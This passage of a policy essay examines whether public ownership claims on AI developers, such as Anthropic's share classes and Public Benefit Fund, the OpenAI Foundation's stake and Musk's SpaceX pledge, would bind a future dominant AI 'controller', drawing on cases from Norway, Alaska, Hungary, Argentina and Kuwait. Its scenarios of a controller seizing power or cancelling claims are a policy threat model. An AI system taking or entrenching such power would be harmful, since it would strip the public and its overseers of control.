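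The calculation works for a fixed payment but not for shares. Someone who owns 40% of a company has a claim on 40% of its profits, so if profits grow a thousandfold, so does the cost of honouring the claim. A controller might be happy to keep everybody comfortable but still refuse to hand over 40% of the economy. A low cost also doesn't favour a transfer over a promise, because a promise to pay everyone $50,000 a year would cost just as little to keep.

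The controller would also have to run out of better uses for the money. That seems likely for someone who wants houses and yachts, but much less likely for someone who wants to settle other planets or fears a rival abroad, since every extra data centre might help. People also occupy land and use energy that a controller might want for its machines. If people with independent incomes could buy machines and organise, a cautious controller might also cancel their claims to make itself safer, even if this saved little money.

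Goodwill also has to last. If there were a 1% chance each year that the controller changed its mind or a less generous successor took over, payments would have about a 37% chance of continuing for a century. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be about 90%. A controller that could live indefinitely or give its machines permanent instructions might be steadier than any dynasty, but a great deal would then depend on its first decision.

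### A controller might want to be legitimate

The difference between a recorded transfer and a promise is clearer if the controller wants people to see its rule as legitimate. Such a controller has to decide who gets what, and any new division invites complaints. It can follow existing titles, which list names and amounts that people already recognise. With only a vague promise to benefit humanity, it would have to choose among hundreds of possible divisions and take the blame for its choice.

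Hume gives this reply some support. He thought that governments rest partly on people's belief in a right to property, and that people defend what they think is right with surprising stubbornness. He also observed that a right seems stronger with age. That is a reason to transfer AI shares early, so that people are used to them before anybody has the power to cancel them. But shares handed out two years before a controller emerged would be too new to benefit much from this effect.

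A controller that wants legitimacy may still dispossess the original owners. William the Conqueror claimed the English throne as the lawful heir of Edward the Confessor, and his officials recorded who had held each estate on the day Edward died. Yet by the time of Domesday Book in 1086, English landowners had lost most of the land, and officials often used those records to settle which confiscated estates William's Norman followers were entitled to. A controller could use a share register in the same way, for example by declaring that everyone who had opposed it had forfeited their shares.

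This reply therefore depends on whose approval the controller wants and what those people think is fair. If a few billionaires owned most of the shares, a controller might win more approval by cancelling them and paying everybody equally. Equal and widespread shares would be safer, because cancelling them would make most people worse off. A controller could also try to change what people think. Hobbes gave the sovereign the right to decide which opinions and books were safe for the public, because he thought people's actions follow from their opinions. AI systems that wrote most of what people read would give a controller more influence over opinion than any seventeenth-century censor had. Concern for legitimacy would restrain a controller most if it wanted the approval of people it could not persuade at will, such as foreign governments, or if it sincerely wanted to deserve its power.

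### Wide ownership might prevent a controller

The remaining reply is that wide ownership might stop anyone from becoming a controller, even if no claim would bind one. Suppose the public's claims are worth 40 while courts work and 5 under a controller, and there is a 20% chance of a controller. The claims are then worth 33 on average. If wide ownership cut that chance to 10%, the average would rise to 36.5. A promise that courts could enforce would also be worth 33 if it left the chance at 20%, so the extra 3.5 comes from making a controller less likely.

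Owners could help to prevent a controller by electing directors who insisted on outside inspections, or who blocked a plan to build AI that obeyed only the chief executive. They would need voting shares to do this. Hume observed that a class of people can own much of a country's property for centuries without gaining power if the constitution gives them none. But if it gives them even a little power, they can gradually extend it, as he thought the House of Commons had done in England. So non-voting shares, which founders would give up most readily, are the least useful for prevention. A few voting shares might achieve more than a large block without votes, provided that the holders used them.

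Shareholders might not want to stop a developer from gaining a decisive advantage. People who owned shares only in the leading developer would profit from its victory, at least until it stopped paying them, and might reward directors for racing ahead. People who owned a little of every developer would have less reason to reward this, but even they would need reliable information about what the companies were building, and managers could withhold or falsify it.

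Wide ownership must also cover the actor most likely to become the controller. Spreading the shares of every American developer would not restrain a foreign government with its own AI project. Shareholders would have to act quickly, too. Most companies hold one shareholder meeting a year. If a developer's capability doubled every month, it would grow 4,096-fold between one meeting and the next, and the shareholders' next vote might come too late to matter.

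## What AI companies have actually handed over so far

Whether a claim would bind a controller matters only if someone holds the claim. Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk have said that the public will share in their companies' future value. Company filings are better evidence than announcements of how much they have handed over, because investors can sue over false statements in a filing.

### The shares Anthropic sold

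Anthropic's clearest transfer to the public is an ordinary share sale. Investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each by the time its offering closed on 20 November, according to Anthropic (2026). They paid about $93.5 billion for roughly 8.4% of the shares then outstanding. Anthropic cannot take those shares back, but the buyers paid full price for them.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes a separate private sale in which seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares. They received Class N shares, which carry the same claim on profits as Class A but no general vote. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic in Class N shares, and Google holds 13.4%. They can manage without votes more easily than small shareholders with no other agreement with Anthropic. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers also have contracts that set out when it can draw on their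 financing and what happens if it fails to pay its rent.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic separates votes from profits more sharply than most listed companies. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters but no claim on profits. Class A shares carry the other 49.9%. Investors who bought in the offering hold roughly an eighth of Class A and so have about 6% of the general vote, including about 1% held by individuals.

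The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects the other four, though one of those seats needs a further approval. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms they can renew without limit. Zinner reports that the trust had one vacancy when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

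So the founders cannot fill the board by themselves. But the blogger thezvi concludes from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which pay nothing and vote only on certain matters. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

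Anthropic defends this arrangement by arguing that ordinary shareholders might push it to put profit ahead of safety. In the filing, it describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Before the founders' share became public, some critics worried that investors would have too much power, an objection Gioino (2026) reported in June in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The Class F share largely answers that objection, since no coalition of outside investors can now win a general vote against the founders.

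It also creates the opposite problem of leaders whom shareholders cannot overrule. The founders decide by majority how to cast their share of the votes, so any four of them control that share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A holders cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote", and that the structure may lead to decisions that hurt the share price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* offers Meta as a warning. For years Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue.

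The founders' share will lapse once most of them have left. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Thezvi expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that wide ownership will stop a controller from emerging, because the public could not elect a director against the founders' wishes even if it bought every Class A share on the market. The trust is a more promising check because it can replace a majority of the board, but Thezvi doubts that it is suited to the job and describes it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

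### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October, a month before the offering, Anthropic announced a fund to hold some of its shares for public purposes. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company commits 5% of its shares if stockholders approve. The board may then add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

According to the final prospectus, cited in Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic has 13.22 billion shares outstanding, or about 18.14 billion including options and other shares it has committed to issue. At the offering price, five per cent of the company is therefore worth about $55 billion by the first count and $75 billion by the second, or between $160 and $220 per American.

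How fast the fund could grow depends on what "every 50%" means. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion (an invented figure) and Anthropic becomes ten times as valuable. If each additional $500 billion counts as a step, there are 18 steps and the fund could reach 41% of the company. If each step is 50% above the last ($1.5 trillion, $2.25 trillion and so on), there are five steps and the fund could reach 15%. The second reading is more likely, because under the first the fund would be due the entire company by the time Anthropic's value had grown 25-fold.

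Anthropic presents this growth as a merit of the plan, and a fixed percentage would give the public less. But the board can decline any of the steps. Adding 2% would cost the other shareholders $30 billion if the company were worth $1.5 trillion, and $200 billion if it were worth $10 trillion. The commitment problem therefore applies to the later steps, because the board would face its most expensive decisions when Anthropic was strongest.

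The first 5% would avoid that weakness if Anthropic actually gave it up. But the fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Putting shares into the fund changes the registered holder, but Anthropic still owns them indirectly, and any dividends would stay within the group. Nobody outside Anthropic gains anything until the fund gives something away, and Anthropic could close the fund and take the shares back unless the fund's own rules or another contract prevented it.

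Three days after the announcement, Anthropic still needed its stockholders' approval and had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Even if stockholders approve the plan, Anthropic would still own the fund, and the owner of an LLC directs it by default.

Anthropic says it chose an LLC over a registered charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, including workers whose jobs AI disrupts. This concern is reasonable, because an American charity would struggle to justify sending money to everyone in an occupation, including those who were well off, and nobody yet knows which occupations will need help. Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying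 or political donations. But choosing an LLC gives up a legal protection, because a charity must keep its assets in charitable use and a state attorney general can sue if it doesn't.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must weigh its shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. This status gives the public little extra protection, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over how directors strike that balance. A translator who lost her job to Claude, for example, could not sue. In a listed company, even shareholders need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

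The fund will hold Class N shares, which carry no votes. These generally convert to voting Class A shares when they pass to an unrelated owner. If the fund gave shares directly to citizens, the citizens would probably get votes as well as a claim on profits, though the founders would still outvote them.

### The founders' and employees' pledges

The founders have promised more than the fund will hold at first. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Financial Express, citing an amended prospectus, reports that each founder had between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares at the end of September, including some options, for a total of about 1.7 billion. At $83 a share, that total is worth $141 billion, and 80% of it is $113 billion.

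Anthropic's prospectus calls these pledges revocable. A founder who kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion, so none of them will need to break it to live well. But a founder could decide that the money would do more good inside Anthropic, or that giving away stock would weaken the founders at a dangerous moment. The seven founders are also the people most likely to be in charge if Anthropic gained a decisive AI advantage, so the pledges depend on the people whose later behaviour is in doubt. Most of their shares are under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell, which may last until November 2027.

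About half of Anthropic's employees pledge shares to charity through a separate programme, and the company matches their pledges. Anthropic says that the fund, the founders' pledges and this programme together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. If that 20% is a percentage of all 18.14 billion shares, the fund accounts for 5 percentage points and the founders for about 7.5, leaving about 7.5 for employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts.

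Once a charity has received shares, neither the donor nor Anthropic can normally get them back, so these gifts could become the hardest part of the 20% to reverse. They may also do more good than an equal payout to every American, since the founders' $113 billion would come to only about $330 each but might save many lives if it went to fighting disease. But the donors choose the charities, no citizen can claim a payment from them, and the votes that come with a pledge go to the employee who makes it.

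### The OpenAI Foundation

The main holder of OpenAI shares on the public's behalf is a separate charity. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a business under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

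The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them at any time. Under the terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model. Formally, this is far more control than the public has at Anthropic. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so the foundation is unlikely to dismiss the company's directors.

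A 26% stake in OpenAI would be worth $325 billion at investors' November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion. The foundation's percentage has probably fallen since the restructuring, because OpenAI has issued new shares to investors. OpenAI has also discussed a wealth fund and a government stake, which would be in addition to the foundation's stake, but both are still proposals.

The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if a condition is met. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in 2040. From the starting valuation of about $500 billion, a tenfold rise would make the company worth $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. The warrant therefore covers the kind of windfall that advance distribution is meant to share. But if OpenAI became a controller in 2032, the foundation would have to wait eight years for shares that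 the company no longer had to issue.

Critics of the restructuring object that the nonprofit gave up a larger claim than it received. OpenAI previously capped what investors could earn, and any profit above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit. Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion (again an invented figure). If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old arrangement. A 26% stake would bring it $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added. If OpenAI paid out only $1 trillion, the old arrangement would have given the nonprofit nothing and the new one would give it $260 billion. Without the warrant, the nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI paid out about $1.35 trillion.

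OpenAI said it needed enormous sums for computing and that investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap. It may well be right that a capped company would have fallen behind and never earned the windfall, most of which would have gone to the nonprofit. Still, while the restructuring helped the foundation in ordinary outcomes, it weakened the public's claim in the case that matters most here, where a single company earns more than any has before.

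### Musk's pledge of SpaceX shares

Musk's plan is the only one of these that would put free shares in ordinary people's own names. He and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, have pledged two SpaceX shares to every child with an active Trump Account. The pledge covers about 140 million shares if all of the nearly 70 million accounts count as active, but only about 54 million if the term is limited to the roughly 27 million accounts that had received any money by the end of October.

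American courts rarely enforce a promise to make a gift, so Musk could probably withdraw the pledge with few legal consequences. Once the shares reached the children's accounts, SpaceX would have to cancel shares belonging to millions of named owners to get them back, whereas Anthropic could recover its fund's shares from a subsidiary. The children's votes would carry very little weight because SpaceX's public offering concentrated power in Musk's hands, as The Straits Times notes. However, the plan is a sounder way to transfer a claim than Anthropic's, and its main defect is that it is still a pledge.

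### Transferred and promised claims

| Claim | Transferred or promised? | Can the giver take it back? | Who votes? | Who receives the income? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Class A shares sold in the offering | Transferred, for $83 each | No | The buyers, within Class A's 49.9% | The buyers |
| First 5% for Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Promised; stockholder approval still needed in October 2026 | Probably, since Anthropic owns the fund | Nobody | The fund, and so Anthropic, until the fund gives it away |
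| Later 2% additions to the fund | Promised, if the board agrees each time | Yes, the board can decline | Nobody | The same as for the first 5% |
| 80% of the Anthropic founders' wealth | Promised | Yes | The founders | The founders, until they give the shares away |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and company matching | Promised until a charity receives the shares | Not normally after a charity has them | Employees gain Class E votes by pledging | The charities, once they have the shares |
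| OpenAI Foundation's stake, 26% in October 2025 | Transferred | Not without the foundation's consent or a court order | The foundation, which appoints every director | The foundation, for charitable purposes |
| OpenAI Foundation's warrant | The right is transferred; the shares are promised for 2040 | Not lawfully | Nobody, until OpenAI issues the shares | Nobody, until OpenAI issues the shares |
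| Two SpaceX shares per active Trump Account | Promised | Probably, until the shares arrive | Musk holds most of the power | The children, once they have the shares |

OpenAI's foundation is the only recipient in the table that already holds a large block of shares without having bought them on the market. It received them in exchange for older rights, so the transfer was partly a trade. All other confirmed transfers went to investors who paid for them.

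Anthropic could change this without giving away more than it says it will. It could put the first 5% into an independent trust, with trustees that neither the founders nor the board could dismiss, and let them choose between nonprofits, displaced workers and equal payments as circumstances changed. This would keep most of the flexibility that led Anthropic to choose an LLC, but the company could no longer take the shares back. It could also replace the board's discretion over later additions with a fixed rule, and issue those shares to the trustees now, to be released as the company's value rises. Investors and suppliers could ask for these terms now, because Anthropic will need their goodwill for years to meet its spending commitments of about $900 billion, nearly all for computing.

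## How funds and savings fared under governments able to override them

Even a completed transfer of ownership can fail if the people who enforce it would gain by breaking it. AI companies are not yet strong enough to test this, but governments have long been able to override ownership of money within their reach. Norway and Alaska built large public funds from oil revenue, and supporters of the 2026 plans for an AI wealth fund cite them as models. Hungary took over most of its citizens' private pension savings in 2010 and 2011. Kuwait owned more than $100 billion abroad when Iraq invaded and occupied the whole country in 1990.

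| | Who held the asset | What protected it | Who could change that | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's oil fund | The central bank, for the finance ministry | A guideline to spend only the expected real return | A majority in parliament | Parliament kept the guideline and accepted a cut in the rate from 4% to 3% |
| Principal of Alaska's fund | A state corporation | The state constitution | Two thirds of each legislative chamber, then the voters | It stayed intact |
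| Alaska's dividend | The same corporation, in a separate earnings account | A formula in ordinary law | The legislature, or the governor by veto | The governor halved it in 2016, and legislators have mostly ignored the formula since |
| Hungary's private pensions | Private funds, in savers' names | Pension law | A majority in parliament | About 97% of savers moved to the state system under pressure |
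| Kuwait's foreign assets | Kuwaiti state bodies in London and elsewhere | Foreign governments and a UN resolution | Those foreign governments | The exiled government kept them |

### Norway's spending rule

When the Norwegian government's budget uses less oil and gas money than the government receives, the finance ministry pays the difference into an account at the central bank. When the budget uses more, the government withdraws money. The bank invests the account in shares, bonds, property, and wind and solar power, all outside Norway. On 30 June 2026 the fund was worth 22,683 billion kroner, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026). Since 1996, governments had put in about 5,600 billion more than they withdrew. The rest, three quarters of the fund, came from investment returns and a weaker krone.

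*Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (Norges Bank Investment Management, 2026) describes the Norwegian people as the fund's owners, "represented by the Government and the Storting" (the parliament). No citizen has a personal claim on the fund, so Norwegians cannot sell a share of it or sue for a payment from it, and they benefit only through what the government spends.

In 2001 Norway's parliament backed a guideline for spending from the country's oil fund. Over time, the government should take out no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, then estimated at 4% a year. It can take more in a recession and should take less in a boom. In 2017 the government lowered the estimate, and so the spending rate, to 3%. Neither the constitution nor the law that governs the fund specifies the percentage. At the fund's mid-2026 value, 4% is 907 billion kroner a year and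 3% is 680 billion, so the lower rate gives the budget 227 billion kroner less a year, or about 40,000 per person. Any 85 of parliament's 169 members could vote for a budget that spent the difference, and could argue for it by citing the fund's return of 4.5% a year after inflation since 1998.

They have probably held back partly because breaking the rule would quickly do harm. To spend the fund at home, the government has to turn foreign money into kroner, which strengthens the currency and hurts exporters. The extra spending also pushes up prices and interest rates. Most Norwegian homeowners have variable-rate mortgages, so many voters would notice within months. The guideline is also a single number that anybody can check, and nearly all the large parties accept it. Weingast thought this kind of prior agreement could restrain a ruler. The Progress Party campaigned for years to spend more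 oil money, yet its leader, Siv Jensen, lowered the rate to 3% as finance minister.

But following the guideline has required very little sacrifice. The fund was worth about 7,500 billion kroner at the start of 2017, and 3% of its value has roughly tripled since then, from 225 billion kroner to 680 billion. Governments could follow the guideline and still spend more in most years. They also collect high taxes from the rest of the economy. Norway's parliament has never had to choose between breaking the guideline and closing hospitals, so its record is weak evidence of what it would do if it had to.

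Norway acted quickly when it seemed that another of the fund's rules might become expensive. An independent council advises on which companies the fund should exclude for ethical reasons. In 2025 Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, warned that the ethical rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. That November the government appointed a committee to review the rules, and temporary guidelines now allow no new exclusions, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *GPFG half year results 2026* (2026).

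Investing abroad keeps Norwegian companies and towns from lobbying the fund to rescue them. Parliament still controls the money, because the central bank follows Norwegian law and would sell foreign shares if parliament told it to. Investing abroad also gives other governments some power over the fund, about 41% of which is in North American shares.

### Alaska's protected principal and unprotected dividend

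Alaska's fund has much stronger legal protection than Norway's. In 1976 the state's voters amended their constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income. The state may use the fund's principal only for investments that produce income. Spending it would require another amendment, proposed by two thirds of each chamber of the legislature and approved by a majority of voters.

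The income is easier for the legislature to spend. Under the amendment, it goes into the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law", and the legislature has passed a law sending it to a separate earnings reserve. Since 1982 the state has paid part of it to residents as a yearly dividend. The legislature had wanted to pay long-standing residents more, but the US Supreme Court ruled that this violated newcomers' right to equal treatment, so every eligible Alaskan gets the same amount.

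The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) describes the formula for the dividend. The fund's managers take 21% of its total net income over the past five years and move half of that from the earnings reserve to a dividend account. The revenue department then divides the account equally among eligible residents. In 2016 the managers expected to move $1.362 billion, which implies that the fund had earned about $13 billion in five years. Each eligible resident would have received about $2,000.

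For more than thirty years, Alaska paid dividends according to a formula, and most Alaskans had good reason to think the payments were automatic. In a 1994 case, the Alaska Supreme Court had called the transfer of money for dividends automatic. But legislators had quietly approved that transfer in every budget since 1982. The state constitution forbids reserving particular revenue for particular purposes, because its drafters wanted legislators to decide each year what to fund. In 1983 the state's law department had warned that paying dividends without a yearly vote might break that rule.

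Oil prices fell sharply after 2014, and Alaska, which has neither a state income tax nor a general sales tax, ran a large deficit. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut the money budgeted for dividends. He crossed out the reference to the dividend formula and the estimate of $1.362 billion, and wrote in $695.65 million. Each eligible resident received $1,022, and the other $666 million stayed in the earnings reserve. Legislators could have overridden the veto with 45 of their 60 votes, but did not. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker later called the cut by far his hardest decision as governor and said it was necessary to ensure future dividends.

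Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former legislators. They argued that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" let the legislature commit the fund's income in advance. If so, the dividend law transferred the money automatically, and a governor had nothing to veto. The court held instead that the 1976 amendment exempted only money going into the fund from the ban on reserving revenue for particular purposes. It ruled that money coming out still needed a yearly appropriation, which a governor could reduce, so the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs." The court found no sign that the voters of 1976 had meant to approve anything broader.

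Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend has not competed very well with other state spending. The dividend formula is still law, but legislators now choose the amount each year. They paid each eligible resident $1,100 in 2017, $1,600 in 2018 and $992 in 2020. In 2022, when high oil prices had raised state revenue, they paid $3,284, including a one-off payment for energy costs. In 2025 they paid $1,000, when the formula would have produced well over $3,000. Since 2018 a separate law has limited what the state takes from the fund each year to about 5% of the fund's average value, and that money has to cover schools, prisons and other state services as well as the dividend. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to pay the full formula amount, but could not get the legislature to agree.

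The principal of Alaska's fund is untouched, and the whole fund was worth more than $80 billion in 2025. Voters have to approve any spending of the principal, and they would be spending their own savings. But one governor and 16 legislators were enough to halve the dividend. The Sanders bill's payments also depend on a yearly vote, so they would have about as much protection as Alaska's dividend and less than its principal.

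Walker's view that he was protecting later dividends has some merit. If the state had both paid full dividends and covered its deficit from the earnings reserve, the reserve might have run low within a few years. But a recipient who had planned on $2,000 had no legal way to object to his judgement, and no way to make later legislators return to the formula once the crisis had eased.

### Private pensions in Hungary and Argentina

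Hungarian savers had something close to what supporters of universal basic capital want. From 1998 most new workers had to join a private pension fund, and older workers could choose to. By 2010 about 3 million people, three quarters of the labour force, belonged to one. Members paid 8% of their gross salary into their own accounts and 1.5% to the state, while their employers paid the state another 24%. At retirement, they would receive a pension from their account plus 75% of the normal state pension.

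The arrangement was expensive for the state, which still had to pay existing pensioners while part of workers' contributions went to private accounts. *Reversing Privatization and Re-Nationalizing Pensions in Hungary* (Szikra, 2018) puts the gap at 1.2% of national income by 2010. That spring Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in parliament. It inherited a deep recession, European Union limits on the budget deficit and loans from the International Monetary Fund, and the private accounts were the largest pool of money available to it.

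Hungary's government took over private pension savings in steps. In October 2010 parliament redirected workers' own contributions from their private accounts to the state for 14 months. In November the economy minister told savers to move their accounts to the state or lose their right to a state pension. Professional Pensions' *Hungary follows Argentina nightmare pension fund ultimatum* reported this the next day. In December parliament made the ultimatum law, giving savers until 31 January 2011 to declare that they wanted to stay in their private funds. The state would automatically take over the account of anyone who did nothing.

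Those who stayed faced a severe penalty. For a hypothetical worker earning 200,000 forints a month, the employer would keep paying the state 48,000 forints a month, but from December 2011 those payments would earn her no pension. In return, she would keep 20,000 forints a month of her own contributions in an account under her name. The government reclassified the employer's contribution as a tax to stop savers from claiming that it gave them pension rights. Parliament had also just taken away the Constitutional Court's power to review most laws on taxes and the budget.

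Professional Pensions reported that 102,000 people, about 3.2% of members, chose to stay in the funds. By June the funds had handed over 2.9 trillion forints, or €11.8 billion, according to IPE's *Pension funds transfer €12bn to Hungarian government* (2011). That is about €4,000 for each person who moved.

Roughly half of the savers' money was in bonds issued by the same Hungarian government that took it over, and the state cancelled these bonds as soon as it received them, IPE later reported. The state used another 434 billion forints to cover its pension system's deficit in 2011, according to the government's *The transformation of the pension system*. The government defended the takeover as a way to reduce the national debt, which it called the country's biggest problem. Savers got back the investment gains on their accounts and the right to a full state pension when they retired.

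They had exchanged property for a promise, the reverse of distributing ownership in advance. Hungary's official statistics recorded the whole amount in 2011 as a capital transfer between households and the government (Kékesi and Kiss, 2011, *The reversal of the pension reform 1998 from a short-term perspective*).

Many of those savers may still have gained. The private funds spent more than 10% of contributions on administration, and Szikra cites an estimate that someone who paid into the mixed system for 20 years would get a pension 10% to 12.5% lower than someone who had stayed entirely with the state. She criticises how the government pushed the change through but judges its overall effect to be positive, with state pensions more financially secure and somewhat higher relative to wages. The change did less for the national debt, which by 2013 was back to its 2010 level of about 82% of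 national income. The savers who moved will be better off only if governments thirty years from now pay the pensions this one promised.

Hungary is evidence against the argument that shares are politically safer when millions of people hold them in their own names. Three million people held these accounts, but the largest demonstration drew about 3,000. Some of the reasons are particular to Hungary, where workers had often joined because the law or an employer made them, and the accounts had performed poorly. But other governments could easily copy the method. Without announcing a confiscation, the state offered people something in return, gave them very little time, and treated silence as consent. A government that wanted citizens' AI shares back could offer each citizen a guaranteed monthly income in exchange, without cancelling any shares. Most people would probably accept if their shares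 paid $9 a year, as in the earlier example of a tenth of Anthropic.

The few who refused did better than the government had threatened. One of them complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in *E.B. v. Hungary* (2013). While her case was pending, parliament redirected the refusers' future contributions to the state at the end of 2011, then restored their right to earn a state pension in July 2012. The court rejected her complaint, finding that her old savings were still in her account, that her later contributions had earned her state pension rights, and that she had chosen her position herself.

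She kept her savings and got her state pension rights back, though nobody could have known in January 2011 that this would happen. Getting the money out could be slow. In *Gara v. Hungary*, a case before the European Court of Human Rights, a man who retired in 2013 complained that he could not draw the private part of his pension until 2017 because the authorities had issued the necessary rules too late. The government replied that he could have taken it as a lump sum by January 2015.

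In late 2008, during the financial crisis, Argentina's government under Cristina Fernández de Kirchner moved every private pension account into the state system, along with between $25 billion and $30 billion in assets. Savers received state pension rights and could not keep their private accounts. The private funds had owned shares in dozens of Argentine companies, so the state became a shareholder in all of them and later used its votes to put directors on their boards. If a state did the same with its citizens' voting shares in AI developers, it would gain influence over the technology as well as the money.

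### Kuwait's money abroad

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and soon controlled every court, bank and police station in the country. Much as sceptics expect of a government with that control, it seized $800 million in foreign reserves, $32 million in gold and about $1 billion from commercial banks, according to an International Monetary Fund estimate reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Kuwaiti Assets Are Back in Business*. Iraq was unable to take control of Kuwait's assets abroad, which were worth more than $100 billion and included a tenth of British Petroleum. The Kuwaiti state's legal title was equally good at home and abroad, but Iraq did not control the police in London and New York.

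On the day of the invasion, President George H. W. Bush froze all Kuwaiti government property in the United States at Kuwait's request, as he told Congress in the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to the Speaker* (1991). Britain and other countries also froze Kuwaiti assets. Four days later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 661* (1990) called on every state to protect the assets of Kuwait's legitimate government and not to recognise any regime the occupiers set up. Thirteen members voted for it, and Cuba and Yemen abstained.

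A freeze alone would have left the exiled government penniless, so officials made exceptions for it. The US Treasury Department's *License No. XR-0009* (1990), issued on 7 August, allowed the Kuwait Investment Authority to make transactions based on certifications from Kuwait's ambassador. By late January the Treasury had granted 158 licences to Kuwaiti state bodies. The Bank of England at first approved each transaction separately and later relaxed its rules. By mid-September the Kuwait Investment Office, which managed much of the money from London, was buying shares again.

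In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Hong Kong freezing of Kuwaiti and Iraqi assets* (1990), a British official records telling the Kuwaiti embassy that lawyers were worried about a letter of authority that Kuwaiti companies kept using. The letter had obviously been written during the invasion and was improperly witnessed. The official added that everyone was trying to help. Iraq had captured the ministries and their official stamps, so it could probably have produced a document with fewer flaws, but that would have made no difference because British officials had already decided whose signature they would accept.

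Kuwait's foreign investments also helped keep its protectors together. They earned an estimated $150 million a week, and the exiled rulers promised Turkey $3 billion a year for refusing to carry Iraqi oil through its pipelines. Of the claims compared here, only Kuwait's gave its holders the means to pay for help while their opponent was trying to override them. In the earlier fallback model, almost everything Kuwait owned abroad counted as fallback, because its government could secure it without Iraq's agreement.

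But Kuwait had exchanged dependence on one government for dependence on several others. The US Treasury could revoke its licence at any time. On the same day and under the same law, President Bush froze Iraq's property without Iraq's consent. Host governments had been less helpful to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. After the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940, Sweden gave it the Baltic gold in Swedish vaults. Britain kept the gold it held until the 1960s, then sold it and used the proceeds to settle British claims against Moscow. Both countries made amends only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Kuwait was luckier because its hosts wanted Iraq to leave and were prepared to go to war over it.

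Kuwait's foreign investments survived, but they belonged to the state rather than to ordinary Kuwaitis, and its rulers decided who would benefit. Euromoney's *Inside the Kuwait Investment Office* describes a small group of ministers and managers who answered to no shareholders, trustees or parliament. The emir had suspended the national assembly in 1986. The government in exile considered lending Kuwaitis abroad up to $90,000 each, but only if they could prove they had assets at home.

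Rebuilding after the war also put pressure on Kuwait's savings. Since 1976 the country had put at least 10% of state revenue into a fund for future generations, according to the Kuwait Investment Authority's *About KIA*. In 1991 officials planned to draw on the foreign reserves for reconstruction, which was estimated to cost $50 billion to $100 billion, The Christian Science Monitor's *Kuwait Promises Work for Britain* reported. This was a sensible use of the reserves, but it left less for future generations.

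### Why some claims held and others gave way

The legal strength of a claim does not explain these outcomes very well. Norway's guideline is the weakest of the rules, yet parliament has kept it. Nearly all the Hungarians lost their accounts, even though these were private and in their own names. Alaska's constitutional protection of the principal worked, but legislators never needed that money because the earnings reserve was easier to spend.

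Financial pressure explains more. The governments of Alaska, Hungary and Argentina were all in financial trouble when they acted, while Norway's has not been in comparable trouble since it started saving. These are only a few cases, and many governments in trouble have left pension savings alone. Still, if a shortage of government money is the main danger, the public's claims on AI could be most at risk well before anyone has a decisive AI advantage. Most rich countries depend heavily on taxing wages, so if machines began to replace workers, tax revenue would fall and welfare spending would rise while the public's AI shares were becoming valuable. A finance minister would then be strongly tempted to draw on those shares.

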